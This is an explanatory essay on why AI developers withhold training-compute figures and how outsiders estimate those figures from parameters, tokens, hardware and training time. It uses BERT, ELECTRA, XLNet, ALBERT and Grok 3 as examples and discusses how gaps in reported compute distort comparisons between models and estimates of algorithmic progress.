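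Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision to withhold details of GPT-4 in an interview with The Verge. He called the competitive and safety reasons "self evident", according to a copy of the article on Downes.ca. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter critical of the decision, reports that he ranked competition first because many companies wanted to build a model like GPT-4. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying "Flat out, we were wrong" about OpenAI's earlier habit of sharing its research. That remark was about openness in general, and he did not explain how a compute figure could be dangerous.

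Luccioni and colleagues found that the share of notable models with published energy or emissions figures peaked at 10 percent in 2022 and then fell sharply. They link the fall to models becoming more commercial and suggest that the success of ChatGPT may have triggered it. The timing is consistent with this, but it is only circumstantial evidence of why companies that gave no explanation left the figures out.

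Some companies have stated their motives more recently. Wan and colleagues report that companies withheld compute figures as trade secrets or because rivals might use them for reverse engineering, and that Google argued that FLOP figures would help its competitors. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive used this phrase about the company's openness on how its technology works, and that he favoured the idea of publishing more research. He was answering questions on Reddit and was not talking specifically about compute.

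### Is the secrecy justified?

Developers have a competitive reason to withhold compute totals, even though these seem to reveal nothing about how a model works. If error falls predictably as compute increases, a rival who knows both a model's score and its compute can tell how efficient the developer's methods are. If the model scores far better than its compute would suggest, the rival learns that there is a better method to find. The rival can also use the figure to estimate how much compute it would need to catch up.

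However, secrecy only partly protects the number. *Please Report Your Compute*, published in the same year as GPT-4, estimated the model's training compute at up to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and large competitors could presumably make better estimates. Without a figure from OpenAI, nobody can say how good the paper's estimate is, which inconveniences rivals as well as everybody else.

Luccioni and colleagues reply that other competitive industries manage to be open, since food companies list their ingredients and healthcare companies disclose side effects. The comparison works better for energy use, which reveals little about a model's design, than for the exact chips and hours, which reveal more about how the model was made. Food companies also list ingredients because the law requires all of them to, so the comparison is a better argument for a rule than for one company to go first.

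Some commercial developers have published their figures voluntarily. AI21 Labs, which sells language models to businesses, disclosed 6.00 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and an energy range of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours for its model in 2024. Wan and colleagues noted that it had stopped disclosing these figures by 2025, but they gave no reason. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in their 2025 index. Nine of the 100 items concern compute, so IBM must have disclosed at least four of those. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company cares about it. They suspect that the largest developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

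The safety argument is harder to assess because OpenAI did not explain it. The most plausible version is that publishing details about powerful models helps more people build them, including people who would do so carelessly. This is a serious reason to withhold a training method, but a much weaker reason to withhold a FLOP total, which shows only how much computation the training used.

There are also safety arguments for publishing the figures. *Please Report Your Compute* argues that compute figures help researchers predict when new and possibly risky abilities will appear, and help regulators decide which models need special review. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 report that predicting future abilities accurately is important for safety, but outsiders cannot use the report's curve to make such predictions without knowing the scale. Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past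 approach to openly sharing research*, a repost of the Verge article, reports critics' complaint that secrecy makes it harder to replicate the work and to develop safeguards against the threats such models pose.

When developers withhold figures, inaccurate estimates can also spread in their place. Luccioni and colleagues looked at 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 claimed a request takes 3 watt-hours, or ten times as much as a Google search. They traced the claim to a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection to OpenAI, and to a figure for search that Google published in 2009. They think inflated estimates damage developers' reputations and so make developers even less willing to disclose figures. That is possible, but they don't cite a developer who gave this as a reason.

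Neither competition nor safety clearly requires companies to withhold these figures permanently. A company could publish them a year or two late, once its rivals had moved on to larger models. In 2023, OpenAI offered to share details privately with selected third parties, which could help an auditor but not a researcher trying to compare GPT-4 with another model.

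## How closely can compute be worked out from an incomplete report?

For many of these models, an outsider can estimate training compute to within a factor of about three. Available estimates for BERT-Large, whose developers reported more than most, range from 1.0 to 9.0 petaflop/s-days.

Training compute can be estimated in two main ways. One is to calculate the number of operations needed from the model's size and the amount of training text. The other is to calculate how much arithmetic the chips could have done in the time they ran, then reduce that figure to account for utilization. The methods use different facts, so if a paper leaves out something one method needs, the other may still be usable.

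### Counting the operations

The usual approximation applies to a dense transformer, meaning one that uses all of its parameters for every token:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

The number of tokens processed is the number of training steps times the passages per step times the tokens per passage. Text that the model trains on ten times counts ten times.

The 6 FLOP per parameter per token consist of 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. The forward pass multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations. The backward pass calculates how the model's error depends on each layer's parameters, so that training can adjust them, and on the layer's inputs, because the same calculation in the layer below needs that result. Epoch AI explains that each of these two calculations takes about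 as many operations as the forward pass. Estimators ignore the arithmetic of updating the parameters because it happens only once per batch, usually after many thousands of tokens.

The approximation is rough even for ordinary models. Epoch AI calculated 6.97 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP for the original 2017 Transformer by going through it layer by layer. Putting that model's 213 million parameters into the short formula gives 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>, or 38 percent more. Most of the difference comes from about 60 million parameters in the tables that turn words into numbers, because Epoch AI counts looking up a word as zero FLOP.

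Larger errors arise when the number of parameters doesn't match the work done per token:

- ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer, so the formula gives a total that is too low by roughly the number of layers. Clark and colleagues put ALBERT at 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the highest of the models they list, although it has fewer parameters than BERT-Large.
- ELECTRA trains a smaller helper model alongside the main one. Clark and colleagues gave their own BERT-Large 464,000 steps to match the compute of 400,000 ELECTRA steps, so the helper added about 16 percent. The published parameter count does not include it.
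- Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI counts only the active experts. If a model had 600 billion parameters and used 40 billion for each token, the full count would give a total 15 times too high.

When a model is trained in several stages, a compute count covers only the stages for which the developer has published token numbers. Many recent models go through reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which they write answers and learn from a score. Writing an answer takes only forward passes, so the factor of 6 does not fit those tokens even if their number is known.

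### Hardware and time

The other method, a formula that Aßenmacher and Heumann took from OpenAI, multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilization. It doesn't require knowing the model's design.

Epoch AI's example is Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that completes pictures. OpenAI wrote that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100's top speed is 125 teraFLOP/s, and Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 30 percent:

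2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

OpenAI had not named the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, reasoning that a company training a large model in 2020 would have wanted the extra speed.

This method works for mixture-of-experts models, because the chips' speed does not depend on which parameters they are using. Its least certain input is the utilization rate. Among the values Epoch AI collected in its explainer are 25 percent for GPT-3, 39 percent for Google's GShard model, and 43 to 52 percent for a team that tried to maximise the rate. One author put it at 10 percent for people who don't try hard to optimise their code. An estimate that assumes a third could therefore be more than three times too high for a poorly optimised run.

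Compute is also harder to estimate when a model was trained in several stages. A time reported for pretraining alone omits the later stages, while the time a project occupied its chips may include restarts and idle days.

Epoch AI prefers counting operations where the paper allows it, because the count needs no guess about utilization. When it applied both methods to a few models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

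### BERT-Large, step by step

Devlin and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens for the first 90 percent of BERT's million steps and 512 tokens for the rest, with 256 passages per step:

900,000 × 256 × 128 = 2.95 × 10<sup>10</sup> tokens

100,000 × 256 × 512 = 1.31 × 10<sup>10</sup> tokens

The total is 4.26 × 10<sup>10</sup> tokens. With 340 million parameters, the formula gives:

6 × 340,000,000 × 4.26 × 10<sup>10</sup> = 8.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or 1.0 petaflop/s-day

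Aßenmacher and Heumann estimated compute from hardware and training time. They give two figures for the same model, 3.84 and 8.96 petaflop/s-days, one for each TPU generation. Clark and colleagues counted operations and list 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or about 2.2 petaflop/s-days.

| Estimate for BERT-Large | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Count, with short passages for 90 percent of the steps | 8.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.0 |
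| Clark and colleagues | 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.2 |
| Count, with 512 tokens per passage at every step | 2.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 3.1 |
| Aßenmacher and Heumann, if the chips were v2 | 3.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 3.84 |
| Aßenmacher and Heumann, if the chips were v3 | 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 8.96 |

### How Clark and colleagues counted

Clark and colleagues did not state which passage length they used for BERT-Large, but their total shows it fairly clearly. Because they gave the backward pass the same cost as the forward pass, their factor is about 4 instead of 6. If every passage had 512 tokens, the model processed 1.31 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens, and with their figure of 335 million parameters the total is:

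4 × 335,000,000 × 1.31 × 10<sup>11</sup> = 1.76 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP

Attention relates the tokens of a passage to each other, and the short formula leaves out the part of this calculation that grows with passage length. Under Epoch AI's more detailed formula, this part comes to about 7 percent for BERT-Large at 512 tokens. Adding it gives 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup>, which matches the figure that Clark and colleagues list. The same calculation for BERT-Base comes within a few percent of their 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Elsewhere in the paper, they give BERT-Base's passage length as 512 tokens.

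*FLOPs Computation* (2019), a web page with what appears to be a copy of their counting script, provides some further evidence. The script doubles the FLOP count of a forward pass to cover the backward pass, and its default passage length is 512.

Their assumption about the backward pass seems to be a mistake, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass. By the usual convention, all of their totals are therefore about a third too low, including those for ELECTRA. The ratios between models hardly change, because the same factor applies to each.

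### Why the BERT-Large estimates differ ninefold

Three choices account for the gap between the lowest and highest estimates. Counting 512 tokens for every passage multiplies the total by 3.1. Basing the estimate on v2 chips at one-third utilization, instead of on that token count, adds another 24 percent. Assuming v3 chips instead of v2 multiplies the result by 2.3.

The passage length is uncertain because Devlin and colleagues gave two conflicting descriptions of it. They gave the batch as 256 passages of 512 tokens, or 128,000 tokens, and wrote that a million such steps came to about 40 passes over their text of 3.3 billion words. But they also reported using short passages for 90 percent of the steps, which at 256 passages per batch would come to only about 13 passes over the text. They may have calculated the 40 passes without allowing for the short passages, or they may have put four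 times as many short passages in each batch, which would have kept it at 128,000 tokens.

The team shortened the passages to save time, which favours the lower count. Fitting more short passages into each batch would have saved only the extra attention work, a few percent of the operations. Utilization favours the higher count. The lower count implies that the chips ran at 9 percent of their peak speed if they were v2, or 4 percent if they were v3. The higher count implies 27 or 12 percent, which is more plausible for a team at Google.

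Utilization alone isn't enough to tell which chips Devlin and colleagues used, because low rates did occur. Clark and colleagues retrained BERT-Base at full passage length on 16 v3 TPUs in four days. If they meant 16 chips, utilization was about 15 percent.

Training BERT-Large took at most about 3.3 petaflop/s-days, even assuming full-length passages at every step and counting the attention computation. Aßenmacher and Heumann's figure for v3 chips must therefore be at least 2.7 times too high, and their figure for v2 chips slightly too high. The true total is probably between 1.0 and 3.3 petaflop/s-days. Devlin and colleagues could have removed most of the uncertainty by stating the number of tokens processed.

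### XLNet and other cross-checks

XLNet's compute can apparently be worked out much more closely. Aßenmacher and Heumann's figure of 44.8 petaflop/s-days is about 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is also the figure Clark and colleagues list.

The match is probably a coincidence, because Aßenmacher and Heumann's figure seems to describe XLNet's first training run of 2.5 days, not the later one of 5.5 days. Test scores support this. Aßenmacher and Heumann list a score of 88.8 for XLNet on the second version of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, while Clark and colleagues list 90.6. The higher score must come from the later model, and Clark and colleagues presumably counted that model's operations too.

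For the 5.5-day run, compute estimated from hardware and training time is 98.6 petaflop/s-days, or 8.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, 2.2 times Clark and colleagues' count. Raising their count by half to correct for the backward pass reduces the difference to a factor of 1.5. This is good agreement for two independent methods, and much better than for BERT-Large.

The table compares the methods for four models. The counts for XLNet and RoBERTa are Clark and colleagues' figures with the same correction.

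| Model | Hardware and time, at one-third utilization | Operations counted | Utilization that would make them agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, if on v2 chips | 3.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.9 to 2.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 9 to 27% |
| XLNet, 5.5-day run | 8.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 5.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 23% |
| RoBERTa, about 5 days | 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 34% |

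The RoBERTa row uses the V100's top speed of 125 teraFLOP/s. Epoch AI warns that few programs reach this speed, because the chip's fastest circuits need 16-bit numbers and a model whose dimensions suit them. In its list of training runs on large clusters, Epoch AI gives RoBERTa's compute as 8.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is between the two estimates in the table.

The methods can agree well when a developer publishes enough, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, multiplies 6 by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens to get 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the total that Meta also stated. R&D World reports roughly 31 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100. At that chip's peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, these figures imply 34 percent utilization.

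The implied utilization is below a third in all three of the older models. This is a small sample, but it suggests that Aßenmacher and Heumann assumed too high a utilization for 2018 and 2019, and that their other estimates from hardware and time may also be too high.

### How Epoch AI estimates and grades compute

Epoch AI enters a developer's own compute total if there is one. Otherwise it estimates the total by counting operations or, failing that, from hardware and training time. The table's notes on Nemotron-4 340B, a 2024 Nvidia model, show how one method can be used when a report lacks the data for the other. Nvidia reported up to 6,144 H100s and a utilization of 41 to 42 percent, but left out a figure needed for the hardware method, evidently the training time. Epoch AI therefore multiplied 6 by 340 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens to get 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At the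 reported utilization, the run would have taken about 84 days if all the chips ran throughout.

According to Epoch AI, the developers of several of the largest models published too little for either method. In these cases, the group estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute across models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would typically have needed. The method assumes that the model used its compute about as efficiently as the known ones, so it can't help readers who want to find out whether it did. Epoch AI tells users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects test scores, since the argument would be circular.

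According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, each entry in the database has a grade, which has stood for a 90 percent confidence interval since June 2024.

| Grade | Interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Up to 3 times too high or too low | The developer reported the figure, or only the utilization is missing |
| Likely | Up to 10 times | Something else is unclear, such as the number format, which could change the estimate for MedBERT, a medical model trained on one V100, fourfold |
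| Speculative | Up to 31 times | Epoch AI had to guess the hardware and the time from indirect reports |

These intervals are wide. A "Confident" estimate of 3 petaflop/s-days for BERT-Large would allow anything from 1 to 9, the entire spread in the table above. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from test scores and graded the estimate "Speculative", so its interval runs from about 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>.

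The grade can also make a compute figure look less certain than it is, because it describes whichever is least certain of compute, parameters and training text size. GPT-4 is graded "Speculative", but the notes give its compute as 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with an interval of 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is narrower than the "Confident" interval.

### Grok 3

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in training. Epoch AI's database has no parameter count for it and lists its training text as unspecified, so nobody outside xAI can count the training operations.

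Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.64 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It based this on the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s and on xAI's statements that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 used around 15 times as much as Grok 2. Both comparisons ultimately depend on GPT-4's compute, which is also an estimate.

Other public statements give lower figures. Tom's Hardware quoted Musk as writing that pretraining took "10X more compute than Grok 2". Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2 is 2.96 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so ten times that is 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> and fifteen times is 4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Musk's remark covered only pretraining, so both multiples could be right.

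R&D World reports that training Grok 3 took around 200 million GPU-hours, or about 83 days on the whole cluster. Running H100s for that long at 30 to 50 percent utilization gives 2.1 to 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate would require 65 percent utilization, which is above its own typical range. Either the chips ran at unusually high utilization, the reported GPU-hours are too low, or Epoch AI's estimate is somewhat too high.

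## What do missing figures do to comparisons between models?

A new language model usually differs from the one it replaces in its design, training text and training compute. Any of the three could explain a higher score. Readers who don't know how much compute went into each model can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new design.

### BERT-Base and GPT

Aßenmacher and Heumann used the example of BERT-Base and GPT, which are nearly the same size, at 110 and 117 million parameters. BERT-Base scored 5.5 points higher on the GLUE leaderboard. The obvious explanation is that BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, while GPT uses only the words before it.

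BERT-Base trained on at least twice as much text as GPT, and it may have used more compute. Aßenmacher and Heumann estimated 0.96 petaflop/s-days for GPT and either 0.96 or 2.24 for BERT-Base, depending on which TPU generation it trained on.

Aßenmacher and Heumann criticized claims that one design beats another on some task. They wanted authors to state how much text the models trained on, its quality and subject area, and how long training took. Training time alone is too loose a condition, since four days on 16 chips is a different amount of training from four days on 64. A fair claim would need a FLOP total, or the type and number of chips as well as the time.

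Some teams had already run comparisons of this kind. Yang and colleagues trained a version of XLNet the size of BERT-Base on the same text. By Clark and colleagues' count, the two models also used almost the same compute (6.6 and 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP). The results differed by test:

| Test | XLNet's lead over BERT, Large versions | XLNet's lead over BERT, Base versions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, questions about Wikipedia articles | 6.9 points | 5.0 points |
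| RACE, English exam questions for Chinese pupils | 9.8 points | 1.1 points |

The Large versions differed in training text and compute as well as design. If XLNet's design helps large and small models about equally, it seems to explain most of XLNet's lead on SQuAD but very little of its lead on RACE.

### ELECTRA's compute table

Clark and colleagues list training compute alongside GLUE scores for their own models and the best-known models of 2018 and 2019. Their compute totals are about a third too low by the usual convention, but this hardly affects the ratios between models.

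| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to BERT-Large | GLUE test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 335 million | 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1 | 79.8 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 335 million | 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 16 | 89.5 |
| RoBERTa | 356 million | 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 17 | 88.1 |
| XLNet | 360 million | 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 21 | 89.1 |
| ALBERT | 235 million | 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 160 | 89.0 |

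ALBERT has the fewest parameters of the five models in the table but used by far the most compute. It used ten times as much as ELECTRA and scored half a point lower. A reader who saw only parameters and scores would have thought it the most efficient of the five. Lan and colleagues reported that ALBERT needed more compute than BERT-Large and took about three times as long to process the same text, but they didn't give a total for its training compute. The name, short for "A Lite BERT", also suggests that it needed less compute than BERT.

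The ratio of 160 assumes that BERT trained on full-length passages throughout. If most of the passages were short, the ratio is about 500.

The scores in the table are also not directly comparable, because the BERT-Large score comes from a single model and the other four come from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several trained models. When Clark and colleagues compared single models without special tricks, ELECTRA's lead over BERT-Large fell from 9.7 points to 5.3.

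Much of the gap between the average GLUE scores of BERT-Large and ELECTRA came from WNLI, one of the nine GLUE tests, which has only 146 test questions. BERT-Large scored 65.1 on WNLI, while ELECTRA scored 92.5 after Clark and colleagues used a method designed for that test. This difference added 3.4 points to the gap.

Aßenmacher and Heumann noticed that XLNet's lead was similarly inflated. An XLNet ensemble beat BERT-Large by 7.9 points on the leaderboard, more than twice the lead of a single XLNet model.

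Clark and colleagues made their table despite the gaps in the papers, but readers in 2019 had to judge each new record without it.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Researchers have to hold compute constant to find out what a design contributes. Clark and colleagues did this by training their own BERT-Large with the same compute as a shorter ELECTRA run. The scores below are averages for single models on the GLUE development set, the questions researchers use to check models before the final test.

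| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, original | 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 84.0 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 6.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 87.9 |
| BERT-Large, retrained by Clark and colleagues | 7.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 87.2 |
| ELECTRA-Large, 400,000 steps | 7.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa, 500,000 steps | 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 88.9 |
| ELECTRA-Large, 1.75 million steps | 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 89.5 |

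The shorter ELECTRA run scored 5.0 points higher than the original BERT-Large. The retrained BERT closed 3.2 points of that gap without ELECTRA's new training task, using 3.7 times as much compute, ten times as much text and a few changed settings. That leaves 1.8 points, about a third of the gap, for the new task.

Even a 1.8-point lead over the retrained BERT may overstate the benefit of ELECTRA's design. A shorter run of RoBERTa, which shares BERT's design, scored 0.7 points higher than the retrained BERT with slightly less compute. Clark and colleagues were surprised by this and suspected that their models needed more tuning or would have done better on RoBERTa's training text. ELECTRA's lead over that RoBERTa run is only 1.1 points. Equal compute therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since one team may have tuned its settings better than another.

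ELECTRA's new pretraining task helped smaller models more. At equal compute, ELECTRA beat BERT by 2.9 points at Base size and 4.8 points at Small size.

Clark and colleagues also tested which part of the new task helped. BERT learns only from the 15 percent of tokens hidden from it, but ELECTRA learns by judging every token. When they limited ELECTRA to learning from 15 percent of the tokens, its score fell from 85.0 to 82.4, almost the same as BERT's 82.2. This is much stronger evidence about the design than a leaderboard ranking.

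### Comparisons at equal training time

Lan and colleagues compared ALBERT with BERT-Large at equal training steps and then at roughly equal training time. After 125,000 steps each, ALBERT's average over several tests was 3.5 points higher (88.7 against 85.2). But each ALBERT step took about three times as long, so they also trained BERT-Large for 400,000 steps, which took 34 hours, against 32 hours for ALBERT's 125,000. BERT-Large then scored 87.2, which cut ALBERT's lead to 1.5 points. Most of the remaining lead came from RACE, where ALBERT led by 5.2 points. The two models tied on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

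Equal time did not mean equal compute. Most of the arithmetic in a transformer grows with the number of layers and with the square of their width, which is how many values the model keeps for each token. The BERT-Large in this test has 24 layers of width 1,024, and the ALBERT has 12 layers of width 4,096:

(12 × 4,096<sup>2</sup>) ÷ (24 × 1,024<sup>2</sup>) = 8

Each ALBERT step took about eight times as many operations as a BERT-Large step, and ALBERT performed about 2.5 times as many operations in its 32-hour run as BERT-Large did in 34 hours. With the same number of operations as ALBERT, BERT-Large would have trained for about a million steps and might have closed more of the gap with ALBERT.

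A FLOP total doesn't show how efficiently a model uses its chips. In the same calculation, ALBERT needed eight times the operations per step but only about three times the time, so it made much better use of the chips. This was partly because the chips exchanged less data. Wide layers probably helped too, because chips built for large matrix multiplications run them more efficiently. Clark and colleagues also note that looking up a word's entry in a table needs almost no arithmetic but takes longer than a full multiplication on some chips.

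Equal FLOP and equal training time are both valid bases for comparing models. A researcher asking whether a design learns more from the same amount of computation should compare at equal FLOP, and a team with 64 chips and a week should compare at equal time on those chips. A paper that gives FLOP, chips and hours supports both comparisons.

### Was BERT's design or its training the limit?

Liu and colleagues kept BERT's design but changed how they trained it. They trained for longer on more text, used larger batches, dropped one of BERT's two training tasks and picked new words to hide each time the model saw a passage. The resulting model, RoBERTa, beat BERT-Large by about 5 points on the GLUE development set, and they concluded that BERT had been significantly undertrained.

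Extra text explains only a small part of RoBERTa's gain over BERT-Large. According to Aßenmacher and Heumann, a RoBERTa trained on roughly the same text as BERT beat BERT-Large by 3.8 points. A smaller RoBERTa, with a third of BERT-Large's parameters but trained on the full 160 GB of text, beat it by 2.3 points.

In the single-model scores that Lan and colleagues list, the first XLNet averages 87.4, against 84.0 for BERT-Large and 88.9 for RoBERTa. Within weeks, better training had put BERT's design back ahead of XLNet, which had seemed to overtake it. Yang and colleagues then retrained XLNet with RoBERTa's settings, and in ELECTRA's table the retrained model leads RoBERTa by a point with 1.2 times the compute. Readers who followed only the leaderboard could easily have taken each change in ranking as evidence about design.

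In *On “Scientific Debt” in NLP*, Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers across the field often changed several things at once without testing each one or comparing models under similar conditions. They called the resulting backlog of unanswered questions scientific debt. In their view, it makes work harder to reproduce, leads people to misassign credit and leaves them unsure which method to use when.

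One study re-examined BERT's better results over ELMo and GPT to isolate the contribution of BERT's main training task, filling in hidden words using the context on both sides. When the researchers tuned the older models to a similar extent and compared all of them under similar conditions, ELMo, GPT and even simpler variants could match or beat BERT.

This experiment tests the doubt that Aßenmacher and Heumann raised with their example, and the result supports it. The published scores had never compared the models on equal terms, since by Clark and colleagues' count BERT-Base used 19 times as much compute as ELMo and 1.6 times as much as GPT. The finding means that much of BERT's lead may have come from things other than its training task, not that the ELMo and GPT models people could download in 2018 were as good as BERT.

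Reporting hardware, training time and compute is not enough to show whether one model's design is better than another's. The XLNet paper reported the type and number of chips and the training time, but readers still needed RoBERTa to learn how much BERT's design could gain from better training. Readers can see from compute totals that a comparison is uneven, but not what the scores would have been with equal compute. Tuning is even harder to account for, because a total for the final run excludes it.

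### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers now ask the same question about the whole field: how much of the improvement comes from better methods, and how much from more compute? They call the first part algorithmic progress and usually measure it as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score:

efficiency gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new method

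ELECTRA's shorter run and RoBERTa's final run had similar scores, 89.0 and 88.9, but RoBERTa used 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and ELECTRA used 7.1 × 10<sup>20</sup>, an efficiency gain of about 4.5 times. Readers can't calculate that gain if either compute total is missing.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates of the yearly gain from algorithmic progress. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a set performance had halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 times a year in a 2025 paper. The estimates are encouragingly close, but they don't measure the same thing. Amodei's was a guess, although made with inside knowledge, and Gundlach and colleagues used open models and adjusted for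 falling hardware prices.

Errors in compute figures lead to errors in estimates of how much training methods have improved. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Suppose that matching a new model with last year's methods would take 15 times the compute used to train last year's model. If the new model was trained with 5 times as much compute as last year's, the methods became 3 times as efficient. But outsiders often know a model's compute only to within a factor of 3, so the true increase could be anywhere from 1.7 to 15 times. The methods would be about 9 times as efficient at the low end of that range and no more efficient at the high end.

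One way to avoid the problem is to train every model oneself. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model, and covered both design and training settings. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and text at several fixed amounts of compute, up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. This separates the effects of design, data and compute, which Aßenmacher and Heumann could not do.

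At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better text made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so the two gains hardly depended on each other.

If the gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is well below the other estimates, possibly because of scale. The largest runs used less than a sixth of the compute that Clark and colleagues counted for BERT-Base. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models. They also think that better recipes have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a small experiment. Measuring progress at the scale of today's largest models would take enormous budgets or compute figures from the developers.

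### Training losses without compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity is the same measurement on another scale. Pachocki hoped that developers would use this measurement to compare models and agree on safety standards.

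Two days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In it, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had measured for 13 models on the same sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

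If compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by a smaller amount each year under a curve like the one in the GPT-4 report. A faster fall suggests that OpenAI increased compute more quickly, found better methods or training text, or did both.

The chart plots loss against release date, not compute, so it can't show how much of the fall in loss came from scale and how much from algorithmic progress, which means progress per FLOP. A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), offered an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that doesn't require a sudden burst of discovery. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained with much more compute. This is plausible, but it relies on public remarks and outside guesses, and gw doesn't claim to be sure of it. Compute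 figures for each model would show how much of the fall came from scale, but not whether the rest came from old or new research.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 have similar losses. Comparing the compute used to train them would therefore show how much more efficient OpenAI's pretraining became between the two models. If GPT-5.5 took a tenth of the compute, pretraining became ten times as efficient, and if it took the same amount, there was no gain.

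Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures in the series may not correct for this.

Comparisons between companies are even harder. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself listed this among the difficulties.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who cautions that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. The article also gave some information about compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that quotes from it, Anthropic's leading models had mostly used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often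 considerably less. A reply to the post adds that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

This ceiling is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, released in early 2025, so ranking developers by compute alone would probably have placed Anthropic too low. But a ceiling that applies to most of a group of models can't be matched to individual points on a loss curve, so outsiders still can't calculate how much more efficient each model was than the last.

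### Do people who only use a model need the figures?

Missing training figures don't matter to someone choosing between finished models. The developer has already paid for the training, so the user needs to know only how well each model works and what it costs to run. ELECTRA-Large and BERT-Large are the same size, so a user who wants to sort customer emails should take the one that scores higher, however much compute its developers used.

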